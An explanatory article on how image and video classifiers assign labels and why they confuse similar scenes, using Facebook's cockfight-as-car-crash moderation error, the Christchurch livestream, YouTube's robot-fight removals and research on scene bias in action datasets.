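# Why computer vision systems confuse visually similar scenes

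## How an image or video classifier arrives at a label

In October 2021, journalists reported from internal Facebook documents that the company's automated moderation had flagged videos of cockfights as a car crash. Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* (2021) quotes the line "These are clearly cockfighting videos" from an internal report.

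Moderation tools of this sort rely on classifiers, which are models that assign an image or video one or more labels from a list. Developers choose the labels and collect examples of each, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output mostly matches the examples' labels. Hospitals also use classifiers to screen X-rays, and some schools use them to check camera footage for weapons. The steps between the video file and the label explain how a classifier can occasionally give a high score to a label that no person would consider.

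### From frames to an embedding

A video is a series of still pictures, and a classifier typically receives only a few of them. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Forest Machine Operations Using 3D Video Classification* (2025) uses 8 evenly spaced frames from each clip. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a general-purpose image network from Meta, uses 16, including the first and the last. In a one-minute clip, 16 frames works out to one every four seconds, and the network never receives anything that happens entirely between two of them. Software then shrinks the frames and often crops them to a square, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. Cropping a widescreen picture to a central square removes at least 44% of it.

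Each pixel is three numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue. The system in *ViTs for Action Classification in Videos* (2026), built to spot risky tackles in American football practice, takes 32 frames at a time, or about 4.8 million numbers per clip. These pass through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products and passes on the results, usually after a simple non-linear operation.

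Two designs are common. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so that each layer combines neighboring values. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, processes them much as a language model processes words, and combines information from every patch with information from every other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) points out that the convolutional design has the two-dimensional layout of a picture built into every layer, whereas a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training images. The transformer therefore did worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on between 14 million and 300 million.

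For video, a patch can extend through time. The football system turns its 32 frames into 3,136 blocks, each covering 16 by 16 pixels in two successive frames. *ViViT* (2021), the paper behind that design, also describes a simpler variant that encodes each frame separately and relates them in later layers.

Whatever its design, the network reduces the whole input to a much shorter list of numbers, called the embedding. In the football system, the embedding has 768 numbers, and the label depends only on them.

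### From an embedding to a label

The last layer holds one set of weights for each label. It multiplies the embedding by a label's weights, sums the products and adds a constant to get the label's raw score, or logit. This layer is easy to replace. The football system began as a network that others had trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of over 300,000 clips of some 400 human actions. Its developers replaced the 400-output layer with a two-output one, then trained the whole network further. Developers therefore choose the label list for each application, even when the earlier layers are general.

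Raw scores can be negative or arbitrarily large. To make them comparable, most classifiers that choose a single label apply the softmax function, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives step by step. For raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_q$ on a list of $q$ labels, the softmax score of label $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_q}}$$

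Every softmax score lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1.

Take an invented classifier with three labels: car crash, street fight and sport. Somebody uploads a cockfight, and the last layer produces raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, with a sum of 64.7, so the softmax scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The clip has received a high score for a wrong label, and no right label was there to receive it. (The example illustrates the arithmetic. It does not describe Facebook's system or any other company's.)

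The softmax scores depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If the last layer had produced −4, −6 and −7, which might suggest that none of the three labels fits the clip, the softmax scores would again be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Where several labels may apply at once, developers usually convert each raw score separately with a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which keeps low scores low, so −4 becomes 0.02. But a raw score of 4 becomes 0.98, so this only helps if the network gave the unfamiliar clip low raw scores. Developers can also add a "none of these" label. The classifiers in *HACS* (2017), a study of human actions in video, had 200 action labels and one background label. A classifier has to learn that label from examples too, and nobody can collect examples of everything that is not on the list.

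The operators of a moderation system set a threshold, say 0.8, and the system flags any clip whose score for a forbidden label exceeds it. At that threshold, the system flags the hypothetical cockfight clip as a car crash. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would prevent this error, but the system would also miss real crashes that score between 0.8 and 0.9.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights or from weights learned on an earlier task. For each example, the procedure computes the softmax scores and then the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's score. Suppose a training clip of a street fight gets raw scores of 4 for car crash, 2 for street fight and 1 for a third label. The softmax score for street fight is 0.11, so the loss is 2.17. If the clip had shown a car crash, the same raw scores would have given a loss of 0.17.

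The slope of this loss with respect to each raw score equals the softmax score minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. For the street fight, the slope is 0.84 for "car crash", −0.89 for "street fight" and 0.04 for "sport". A training step moves against the slope, so the raw score for "car crash" should go down a good deal, "street fight" should go up by about as much, and "sport" should go down a little. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the loss. The training procedure makes all those changes at once and moves on to the next examples.

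A classifier learns from cockfight clips only if its training examples include some. If they don't, the score a cockfight gets for "car crash" comes from weights that were adjusted using only other kinds of clips. Training also tends to keep widening the gaps between raw scores after the correct label scores highest, because the loss continues to fall. This is one reason a softmax score of 0.84 shouldn't be read as an 84% chance of being right, especially on inputs unlike the training examples.

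The best-known collection of training photographs is ImageNet, which contained 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The yearly competition built on it used 1,000 categories and gave each photograph exactly one correct label. A network that does well on this task has learned to pick the best of 1,000 labels and has not been trained to decline to answer.

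CLIP, an OpenAI model, has no fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Training moved each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the same batch. The user writes the labels as short phrases, and CLIP selects the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The user can add "a cockfight" by typing it, whereas an ordinary classifier would need further training. If the user leaves that phrase out, the softmax function still divides the whole score among the phrases supplied.

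### What makes two scenes similar to a network

The last layer only computes weighted sums of the embedding, so two clips with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same raw scores and usually the same label. Two scenes are "similar" to a network when their embeddings are close, as measured by distance or, in CLIP, by angle. Two clips of a roadside crowd filmed on a shaky phone could have close embeddings even though one shows birds and the other cars.

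*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 finding that human judgements of similarity depend on context and are asymmetric, so people may find A more like B than B like A. A plain distance between two points has neither property. The paper also cites later work in which distances matched human judgement well once researchers had rescaled the dimensions to fit the context, so the mismatch is a matter of degree.

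Feather and colleagues tested the mismatch in 2023, in experiments that *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises. They took a picture, recorded the values it produced at one layer of a network, and constructed a second picture that produced the same values at that layer. Volunteers then sorted the constructed pictures into 16 categories. Pictures matched at an early layer remained partly recognisable, but those matched at deep layers looked like noise, and volunteers sorted them about as accurately as if they had guessed. The result held across more than a dozen networks. Changes in training reduced the mismatch, most of all training on deliberately disturbed images, but none eliminated it. The experiments establish that a network can represent two inputs almost identically when a person would see nothing in common between them. Because the pictures were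 artificial, the experiments do not show how often this happens with natural scenes.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

The features in the embedding depend on the training distribution, which is the mix of input kinds, in their proportions, that the training examples came from. An input is out-of-distribution if its kind is absent or rare in that mix. For the hypothetical classifier with three labels, a cockfight is out-of-distribution.

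The training distribution also contains patterns that arise only from how the data was collected. If most of its crash videos happen to show a ring of bystanders, then bystanders predict the label "car crash" in that data. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation. It works on the training data and on ordinary tests because the correlation holds in both.

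Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its standard form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had been using location rather than shape.

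At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule people expect. The first test could not have exposed the problem, because developers normally split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern in one recurs in the other. Only a test on pictures that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish between the rules. The design of the network also matters, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut. Researchers have learned much about why training so often settles on the easy rule from photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds.

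It is impossible to tell from a wrong label alone whether the classifier used a shortcut. In the invented example, it would have been wrong even without one, because the correct label was not on its list. If "cockfight" had been on the list but had few training examples, a rule about bystanders could have produced the same score of 0.84. A longer list would address the first problem, but the second requires different training data.

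### Measuring how often the label is right

Suppose that the invented system goes through 10,000 clips, of which 100 show a car crash, and raises an alarm whenever the score for "car crash" passes the threshold. A table that sets the true state of affairs against the system's output is called a confusion matrix. With invented counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 80 | 20 |
| No crash | 120 | 9,780 |

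Suppose a system checks 10,000 clips, 100 of which show crashes, and raises 200 alarms, 80 of them correct. Its accuracy, the share of all clips it labels correctly, is (80 + 9,780) / 10,000, or 98.6%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80 of 200, or 40%, so three in five alarms are wrong despite the high accuracy. Its recall, the share of real crashes it finds, is 80 of 100, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of clips without a crash that raise an alarm, is 120 of 9,900, or 1.2%. A system that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, which is why Google's teaching material for developers advises against relying on accuracy for rare classes. Suppose also that 40 of the clips show cockfights and the system flags them all as crashes. Correcting those 40 errors would raise accuracy from 98.6% to 99.0%.

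All these figures change with the threshold. Raising it usually reduces false alarms but misses more real crashes. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two crashes score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clips without crashes score 0.84, 0.3 and 0.1, the crash scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

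With more than two labels, the confusion matrix has one row for each true label and one column for each predicted label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* trains a classifier for ten kinds of clothing to about 83% accuracy, then uses a ten-by-ten matrix to show which garments it confuses. The matrix is the natural place to look for strange confusions, but its rows come from the label list. If "cockfight" is not on the list, the matrix has no row for it, and the error doesn't appear until somebody adds such clips to the test.

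## Cockfights labelled as car crashes: moderation errors at Facebook and YouTube

The cockfight error became public through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before leaving the company in May 2021. Her lawyers filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In October 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* used the documents to report on Facebook's automated moderation, and other outlets summarised its findings.

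### What the documents disclosed

The documents also show that the software labelled livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a car wash, according to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021). ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021) reports that the confusion of cockfights with car crashes puzzled Facebook's own researchers for weeks.

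Nobody has published a root cause, and Techdirt had no explanation when it commented at the time. The public record also doesn't include the number of videos, their scores, the list of labels, or whether the researchers eventually found the cause. They presumably had access to the model and its training data and still did not find the cause quickly, which is a reason for outsiders to be careful about favouring one explanation.

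The two errors probably had different consequences. A harmless label such as "paintball" can keep a shooting from the people who need to see it immediately. A cockfight flagged as a car crash may still have reached a human reviewer, who would have recognised it within seconds.

### How the classifiers worked

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, by eight Facebook researchers (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer et al., 2020), is the fullest public description of this kind of system from those years. It surveys moderation techniques in general, with the caveat that it describes Facebook's own practice only where explicitly stated.

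In the process they describe, classifiers inspect each post as it arrives. If a classifier is very confident that the post breaks a rule, the network may delete it immediately. Less certain cases go to human reviewers, and in the meantime the network may show the post to fewer people, which moderators call demotion. Posts that users report also go to reviewers. Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, describes a similar process in which a model predicts whether a post is, for example, graphic violence, and separate enforcement software decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it for review. A wrong label therefore does not always lead to a wrong action. If the thresholds were, for example, 0.98 for deletion and 0.6 for review, the hypothetical cockfight that scored 0.84 for "car crash" would go to a reviewer.

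Moderation systems commonly split a video into short clips, run each clip through a model that handles space and time together, and combine the results, as Halevy and colleagues explain. The offending part often fills only a few clips, so how the results are combined matters. If one clip out of 20 scores 0.95 for a forbidden label and the others score 0.02, the average is 0.07 and the system misses the violation. Taking the highest score instead would catch it, but then any harmless clip can trigger a false alarm. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of error, 18% of harmless 20-clip videos would raise an alarm. Errors within one video are rarely independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. It is unclear from the reports whether the crash label on a cockfight came from a single odd moment or from high scores throughout the video.

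The classifiers learn largely from reviewers' decisions. When a new kind of content appears, engineers can also write rules that label examples automatically. This is fast, but Halevy and colleagues acknowledge that it is noisy. The number of examples also varies widely by category, because hate speech and nudity are common on social networks while child abuse and trafficking are comparatively rare.

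Facebook also used a shared network called Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, which learned from text and images together across dozens of types of violation. Its training gave less weight to examples it could already classify easily. This should help with difficult cases if the training data contains them.

Halevy and colleagues print photographs of marijuana and fried broccoli side by side and say that current systems could tell them apart, though people would struggle to. Yet systems have confused cockfights with car crashes, which no person would mix up. One plausible reason is that Facebook bans drug sales, so it had reason to collect many pictures of marijuana and its harmless lookalikes, whereas nobody would think of cockfights as lookalikes of car crashes.

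### The Christchurch livestream

Facebook did publish an explanation for a related failure. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed one of the attacks on Facebook for about 17 minutes. Facebook's automatic systems did not react to the video, and no user reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast had ended.

A few days later, Guy Rosen, then a vice president for product management at Facebook, explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) why the company's detection system had not detected the video. He wrote that such a system needs many thousands of examples of the content it is meant to find, and that videos of this kind are "thankfully rare". He added that they are hard to tell from "visually similar, innocuous content" such as livestreamed video games. He argued that reviewers could miss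 a real attack if the system also flagged thousands of game streams.

If one in a million livestreams shows an attack, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would send reviewers about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, even if it never missed one.

An internal document from June 2019, which Haugen also copied, supports part of this account. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* reports that, according to the document, the stream had scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence. At the time, Facebook's systems could detect violations only after five minutes of broadcast. Because so few livestreamed shootings existed, a task force collected police and body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational shootings and simulations. Using this material and an improved version of an existing tool, Facebook could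 flag a livestreamed shooting after about 12 seconds.

This looks like good evidence that a lack of examples had been a large part of the problem, but it is weaker than a controlled experiment because Facebook changed the tool as well as the data. Gizmodo's report also gives no false positive rate for the 12-second result, and a classifier can become faster simply by flagging more videos. Gizmodo also names two later shootings whose streams the systems failed to flag.

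In the published accounts, the Christchurch video received a low score for the right label, not a confident wrong label. The paintball and car-wash labels are a different kind of error, and Ars Technica does not say which shootings received them. Nothing Rosen wrote explains the car-wash label, but his mention of video games helps explain the paintball one, since footage of real shootings, video games and paintball can all show a gun from the shooter's point of view.

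Copies of the video caused the opposite problem. Facebook removed about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, including 300,000 that had got past the checks at upload. The software was comparing new uploads with known footage, which is simpler than recognising violence, but people had cropped the video, filmed it off television screens and recorded it from their desktops. Rosen counted more than 800 visually distinct variants. The software missed some that viewers would have recognised as the same video, so Facebook started comparing soundtracks as well.

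### Possible causes of the cockfight error

Rosen's account does not cover cockfights, so applying its reasons to them is guesswork. Still, a few causes are plausible, and anyone with access to the system could have tested them.

One possibility is that the training data contained few or no labelled cockfights. This fits the uneven supply that Halevy and colleagues describe, and Facebook gave a similar reason for Christchurch. Engineers could check by searching the training data, and finding thousands of correctly labelled cockfights would rule this explanation out. If they found almost none, they could train one copy of the classifier with a thousand labelled cockfights added and another with a thousand extra clips of something else, then test both copies on cockfights from other places and uploaders. If scarcity was the cause, only the copy trained on the added cockfights should improve.

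A scarcity of cockfight training examples can explain why the classifier didn't label the videos as cockfights, but not why it labelled them as car crashes rather than giving them one of many other wrong labels.

Shared cues could explain why the classifier chose "car crash". Both kinds of video may contain shaky phone footage, a sudden collision, a crowd of onlookers and blood, and a classifier that used these cues as a shortcut would also flag cockfights. Engineers could test this by editing the misflagged videos one feature at a time, steadying the picture, masking the onlookers, recolouring the blood or blanking out the birds. If the "car crash" score stayed at 0.84 without the birds but dropped to 0.2 without the onlookers, the classifier was responding to the crowd. The crowd explanation would fail if blanking out the birds lowered the score instead. Heavy editing also makes a video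 unusual, which could itself change the score, so the engineers would need to mask areas of the same size elsewhere in the frame as a control.

Unedited videos can also be used to test whether the classifier relies on crowds and camera shake. If it does, it should give higher crash scores to shaky recordings of street football in front of a crowd and lower scores to cockfights filmed from a tripod. Researchers have run comparable experiments on scene cues in public video classifiers.

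The edited videos have to go through the old classifier before it is retrained. Adding labelled cockfights to the training data would probably also correct a reliance on crowds, because crowds would no longer predict crashes so reliably. Successful retraining would therefore fix the error without revealing its cause.

The training labels could also have been wrong. A rule might have labelled every video with "crash" or "smash" in its title as a car crash, or a reviewer with a short menu of categories might have filed an animal fight under the nearest heading. Either mistake would train the classifier to label some cockfights as crashes. Engineers could draw 500 of the "car crash" training videos at random and have two people label them again without seeing the original label. If 1% were really cockfights, the sample should contain about five. Engineers could also look up the training videos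 whose embeddings are closest to those of the misflagged cockfights. If these are mislabelled animal fights, bad labels are the likely cause, but if they are real crashes with crowds around them, shared cues become a more likely explanation.

Labels can be correct but too coarse. If crashes and animal fights share a training label such as "violent and graphic", training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing them, and their embeddings may end up close together. Any finer classifier that uses those embeddings will then have trouble separating the two. To test for this, engineers can leave the network unchanged and train only a new last layer to separate cockfights from crashes, using a few hundred videos of each. If the new layer does well on videos it wasn't trained on, the network had preserved the difference and the coarse labels didn't cause the confusion. If its accuracy is near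 50% and a network trained with finer labels does much better, that suggests the difference had been lost.

A software fault is also possible. If the table that translates output numbers into label names was wrong, the classifier could have recognised cockfights correctly while the system displayed "car crash". Such a fault would also affect real crashes and should therefore be quick to find. The weeks of puzzlement make this explanation somewhat less likely.

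Based on the public evidence, the most likely explanation may be a combination of a scarcity of training examples, which left the classifier without a good alternative, and shared cues, which led it to choose "car crash". No direct evidence shows that bad labels contributed in this case, though there is a general admission that some training labels are noisy.

### Robot fights removed as animal cruelty

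In August 2019 YouTube apparently made the reverse mistake and took machines for fighting animals. It removed videos of robot combat, a hobby in which builders pit remote-controlled machines against each other. *YouTube removes videos of robots fighting for 'animal cruelty'* (Cuthbertson, 2019) reported that the notices builders received cited a rule against inflicting suffering on animals or forcing them to fight, and gave dog fighting and cockfighting as examples.

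YouTube confirmed very little about the removals. Vice's *YouTube Removed Videos of Robots Fighting, Calling it Animal Abuse* reports that the company said it had removed the videos in error, had already restored them, and had no policy against robot fights. A spokesperson added that, given the volume of videos, "sometimes we make the wrong call", which could refer to a mistake by software or by people.

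The claim that an algorithm removed the videos came from the robot builders. Anthony Murney, one of the first to raise the matter, blamed a new algorithm for detecting animal abuse, and Sarah Pohorecky, who had competed on the television show *BattleBots*, blamed a YouTube AI engineer. Neither cited evidence from inside the company. Adams wrote in *YouTube Mistakenly Bans Robot Battles Citing Animal Cruelty* that it was unclear whether an algorithm or a human reviewer had removed the videos. The number of videos removed is also uncertain. Cuthbertson wrote of hundreds, while Pohorecky estimated from memory that at least 10 to 15 builders had lost some.

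The builders' inference is still reasonable, because a person who watches two machines collide is unlikely to think of animal suffering, and many channels received the same notice within a short time. But a hurried reviewer might have judged the videos by their titles or thumbnails, or approved whatever the software proposed.

The videos' titles may have been a separate cue, because some of the robots were named after animals. But Pohorecky saw no consistent pattern, and one of the removed videos, "MassDestruction 9: Speed Wedge 1 vs Ubersaw", had no animal in its title. A builder could have tested the idea by uploading the same footage under different titles.

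If a video classifier did make the decision, shared cues would be an obvious possible cause here as well. Few ordinary videos show two bodies attacking each other in an enclosed ring, so a classifier that had to separate animal fights from ordinary videos could do well by recognising the attack and the ring without learning what an animal looks like. If the training data had included robot fights labelled as harmless, that rule would have failed during training.

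YouTube learned of its error because the people it affected were notified and had a reason to protest. Someone who uploads a cockfight has no reason to complain that the software called it a car crash. Halevy and colleagues list appeals and their success rate among the measures of a moderation system, but appeals can only reveal mistakes that someone knows about and objects to. Appeals must also be easy to make, and Pohorecky found that YouTube's new interface for creators had moved the appeal button from beside the deleted video to several screens away.

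### What Facebook's published figures measured

The same disclosures started an argument about how well Facebook's moderation worked overall. The company had been reporting that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found nearly 98% before any user reported it. But according to Ars Technica and ETCentric, the company estimated internally in March 2021 that the posts its software removed accounted for only 3–5% of the views of hate speech and 0.6% of the views of violence and incitement. These figures predate Meta's move to language models for moderation, which began in 2026.

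The two hate-speech figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines the public figure, the proactive rate, as the share of removed hate speech that the company found before a user reported it. The internal estimate measures removals as a share of all hate speech, including what nobody found.

Suppose that in one month users publish 20,000 hateful posts, which get a million views. Facebook removes 1,000 of these posts. Its software found 980 of them before anyone reported them, and users reported the other 20. The 980 posts account for 40,000 of the million views. All content on the network gets two billion views that month.

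| Measure | Calculation with invented counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 980 of 1,000 removed posts | 98% |
| Share of violating posts removed by software | 980 of 20,000 hateful posts | 4.9% |
| Share of violating views | 40,000 of 1,000,000 views of hateful posts | 4% |
| Prevalence | 1,000,000 of 2,000,000,000 views of all content | 0.05% |

Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* reconciles the figures with a similar count. However, the internal memos she excerpts refer to the share of hate speech posted, while the news reports refer to views. The difference could be large if a few posts spread widely. According to Ars Technica, Facebook made its estimate by running its tools on a sample of posts and asking human moderators to judge the results.

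The proactive rate can rise without any improvement in detection. Ars Technica reports that around 2019 Facebook deliberately made it harder for users to file reports. In the example, if that halves the number of posts removed after a report from 20 to 10, the proactive rate rises to 99%, even though the software finds no more posts than before and the network removes ten fewer. Halevy and colleagues define the rate more loosely, as the share of violating content that algorithms find before users report it. They say that it compares what the system finds with what it misses, but the figure Facebook published did not make that comparison.

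Rosen, by then the company's vice president of integrity, replied within hours of the newspaper's report, as ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* noted. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that the public should judge the company by prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. For hate speech this was about 0.05%, down by almost half in three quarters. He also objected to counting only removals, because Facebook demoted many posts that it was not sure enough to delete. It required high confidence for automatic deletion so that it would not remove posts that described or condemned hate speech.

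Rosen's point is fair if the question is how much hate speech people see, because demotion reduces views and a measure of removals doesn't count that. AdExchanger's *Facebook Used AI to Identify 95% of the Hate Speech It Removed* reports that Facebook estimated prevalence by sampling viewed content and checking how much of it broke the rules. The estimate therefore includes posts that neither software nor users had caught. But prevalence also depends on how much hate speech people post and how much else they view, so a fall in prevalence doesn't show that the classifiers improved, although Rosen attributed a significant portion of this fall to them. A prevalence of 0.05% still amounts to a million views in the invented month.

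Outsiders had no comparable figure for violence and incitement when the story broke. Facebook first published its metrics for that category in November 2021. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) announced them, along with an audit by the accounting firm EY. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the company had to show that it had adequate controls over how it prepared and calculated the metrics. Even a correctly calculated prevalence may not help to find a particular confusion.

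None of these figures would have revealed the cockfight error, even if Facebook had published them for violent video. When software mislabels a cockfight as a car crash and deletes it, the deletion counts towards the proactive rate like any other. If the software labels a shooting as paintball and leaves it up, the video counts towards that rate only if somebody later removes it. The share of violating views would include views of the shooting, but would not record that the software had mislabelled it.

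High precision doesn't rule out such a confusion either. A memo quoted by Kissane describes the usual method as labelling a hundred thousand items, training a classifier on them and deleting automatically at 95% precision. If a crash classifier with that precision flags 1,000 videos, 50 of the flags are wrong, and all 50 could be cockfights. The precision would be the same if those errors were spread across unrelated subjects.

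An overall figure can hide errors in a particular group, as averages can in medical imaging. Facebook's software was removing posts that drew 3–5% of hate-speech views overall, but the company estimated that it acted on just 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan, where it lacked a list of slurs in the local languages. Facebook could see that gap because it had looked at Afghanistan separately.

Prevalence is also hard to measure for rare content. If cockfights made up one in every million views, a random sample of 100,000 views would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any. Halevy and colleagues say that, for this reason, prevalence cannot be used to measure severe but rare problems such as child safety, and that the network has to substitute the share of its enforcement actions that began with a flag from the software. That share, like the proactive rate, leaves out whatever nobody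 found. To measure the cockfight error, Facebook would have had to collect cockfight videos deliberately and count the labels they received.

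## Actions guessed from the setting: what video classifiers learn

Nobody outside Facebook can test why its software confused cockfights with car crashes, but researchers have run comparable tests on public video classifiers, most of which label human actions. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a man singing on a baseball field. A network whose training clips showed baseball fields only in clips of baseball may label this "playing baseball". Researchers call this reliance on what single frames show, instead of on movement, static bias. They call it scene bias when the cue is the place.

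Choi and colleagues measured how far the place alone gives away the action in UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 actions. They took an image network that others had trained only to name places, and trained a new last layer to turn its embeddings into action labels. This classifier got 59.7% of the clips right, where guessing would get about 1%. Their measure of scene bias is the logarithm of the ratio:

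$$B_{\text{scene}} = \log\frac{59.7}{1.0} = 4.09$$

A dataset would score 0 if the setting did not help predict the action. Diving48, which has 18,000 clips of 48 kinds of dive, scores only 1.26 because pools look much alike. UCF-101's score probably partly reflects objects, because a network trained on places can also respond to a piano or a row of treadmills.

### How video networks combine frames

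The simplest video classifier runs an image network on each frame and averages the scores. An average doesn't depend on order, so this classifier gives a clip the same label when the clip is played backwards. It therefore cannot distinguish opening a door from closing one.

*Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) describes the main designs that add movement. A two-stream network consists of two networks, one that receives ordinary frames and one that receives optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel has moved between neighbouring frames. If a ball moves five pixels to the right in front of a wall, the map holds (5, 0) at the ball and (0, 0) at the wall, and it does not record the wall's colour. The system combines the two networks' predictions at the end.

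A 3D convolution uses filters that cover several successive frames as well as a small area of the picture. A filter with weight −1 on a pixel in one frame and +1 on the same pixel in the next detects change, because its output is zero wherever the two frames match. A filter with weight 0.5 on both frames averages them, so it works equally well on a still picture. Training can produce either kind. Some 3D networks, such as I3D, start with filters that an image network learned from ImageNet photographs, copied along the time axis, so their filters initially average frames.

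Video transformers, like the football system described earlier, can relate a hand in one frame to the same hand a second later, but their design doesn't require it.

### Why Kinetics rewards recognising the place

All of these designs except frame averaging can represent movement. How much they use it depends on which cues in the training clips lower the loss.

Kinetics-400 has labels such as "playing tennis", "parasailing" and "driving tractor". Suppose a network has learned to recognise tennis courts, and this alone brings the softmax score for "playing tennis" to 0.97 on a typical tennis clip. The slope of the loss with respect to that label's raw score is then 0.97 − 1, or −0.03, so such clips do little to train the network to recognise a serve. Clips of people doing something else on a court would penalise relying on the court alone, but Kinetics contains few of them.

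Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, tested how much of Kinetics a network can solve from the setting. They used a person detector to cover everyone in the clips with grey boxes, then trained and tested a 3D convolutional network on the covered and uncovered versions. They also did the reverse, covering everything outside the boxes. Random guessing among the 400 labels would be right 0.25% of the time.

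| Clips used for training | Accuracy on original clips | Accuracy with people covered | Accuracy with background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| People covered | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Background covered | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

The network in the second row was trained with no people visible and still labelled 65.7% of the original clips correctly, less than nine percentage points below the network trained with everyone visible. It was more accurate on some labels, including "long jump" (72% against 62%) and "driving tractor" (76.6% against 68.1%). The split between person and setting is rougher than the table suggests, because the grey boxes moved with the people and may have leaked some information about movement, and the boxes in the third row included some background, such as the snow around a skier.

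Something-Something, another large collection, was an attempt to remove this advantage. Its 174 labels, such as "moving something away from the camera" and "moving something towards the camera", name no particular objects. The same table and cup can appear under both labels, so a single frame hardly helps to tell them apart.

To test how often frame order matters in the two collections, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed annotators clips with the frames shuffled and asked them to choose among 5 to 15 related labels. Shuffled video produces a flicker of false movement, so they displayed successive frames alternately on the left and right of the screen. Compared with normal clips, accuracy fell by 73 percentage points on "ski jumping" and by 47 on "sneezing", which annotators mistook for yawning or nose-blowing.

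Such classes were a minority, though. Even after adding the labels that people often confused with them, the researchers had 32 classes from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something, for which they had set a stricter threshold. A larger proportion of Something-Something's classes depended on frame order, but people could still recognise many of its actions from shuffled frames.

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then compared networks on these 50 "temporal" classes and on 50 "static" classes, where shuffling the frames had made little difference. I3D with ordinary frames had the highest overall accuracy of the eight combinations tested, at 51.5%, but was only 3.6 points better on the temporal classes than on the static ones. R(2+1)D, a network working from optical flow, reached 41.9% overall and was 9.5 points better on the temporal classes. They suspect that I3D's gap is smaller because it was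 first trained on photographs. The choice of training clips also made a difference. A network trained on 40 of the temporal classes adapted better to ten new temporal classes than one of the same design trained on static classes, and the two did about equally well on new static classes.

### Taking the movement out of a clip

Even where people need movement to recognize an action, a network may use little of it. One test is to repeat a single frame for the whole clip and measure how far accuracy falls. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) did this in *What Makes a Video a Video* with C3D, an early 3D convolutional network that takes 16 frames at a time. Its accuracy on single clips dropped from 79% to 54% on UCF-101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics.

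That result may overstate how heavily C3D uses movement, because C3D never trained on perfectly frozen clips and the chosen frame may miss the object that matters. Huang and colleagues separated these effects from the loss of movement with two additions. They trained a second network, without action labels, to turn one frame into a plausible 16-frame clip that produced values inside C3D similar to those from a real clip. They also tried several frames and kept the one that gave C3D's highest softmax score, whether or not the prediction was correct. C3D still received no information about how anything in the real clip had moved.

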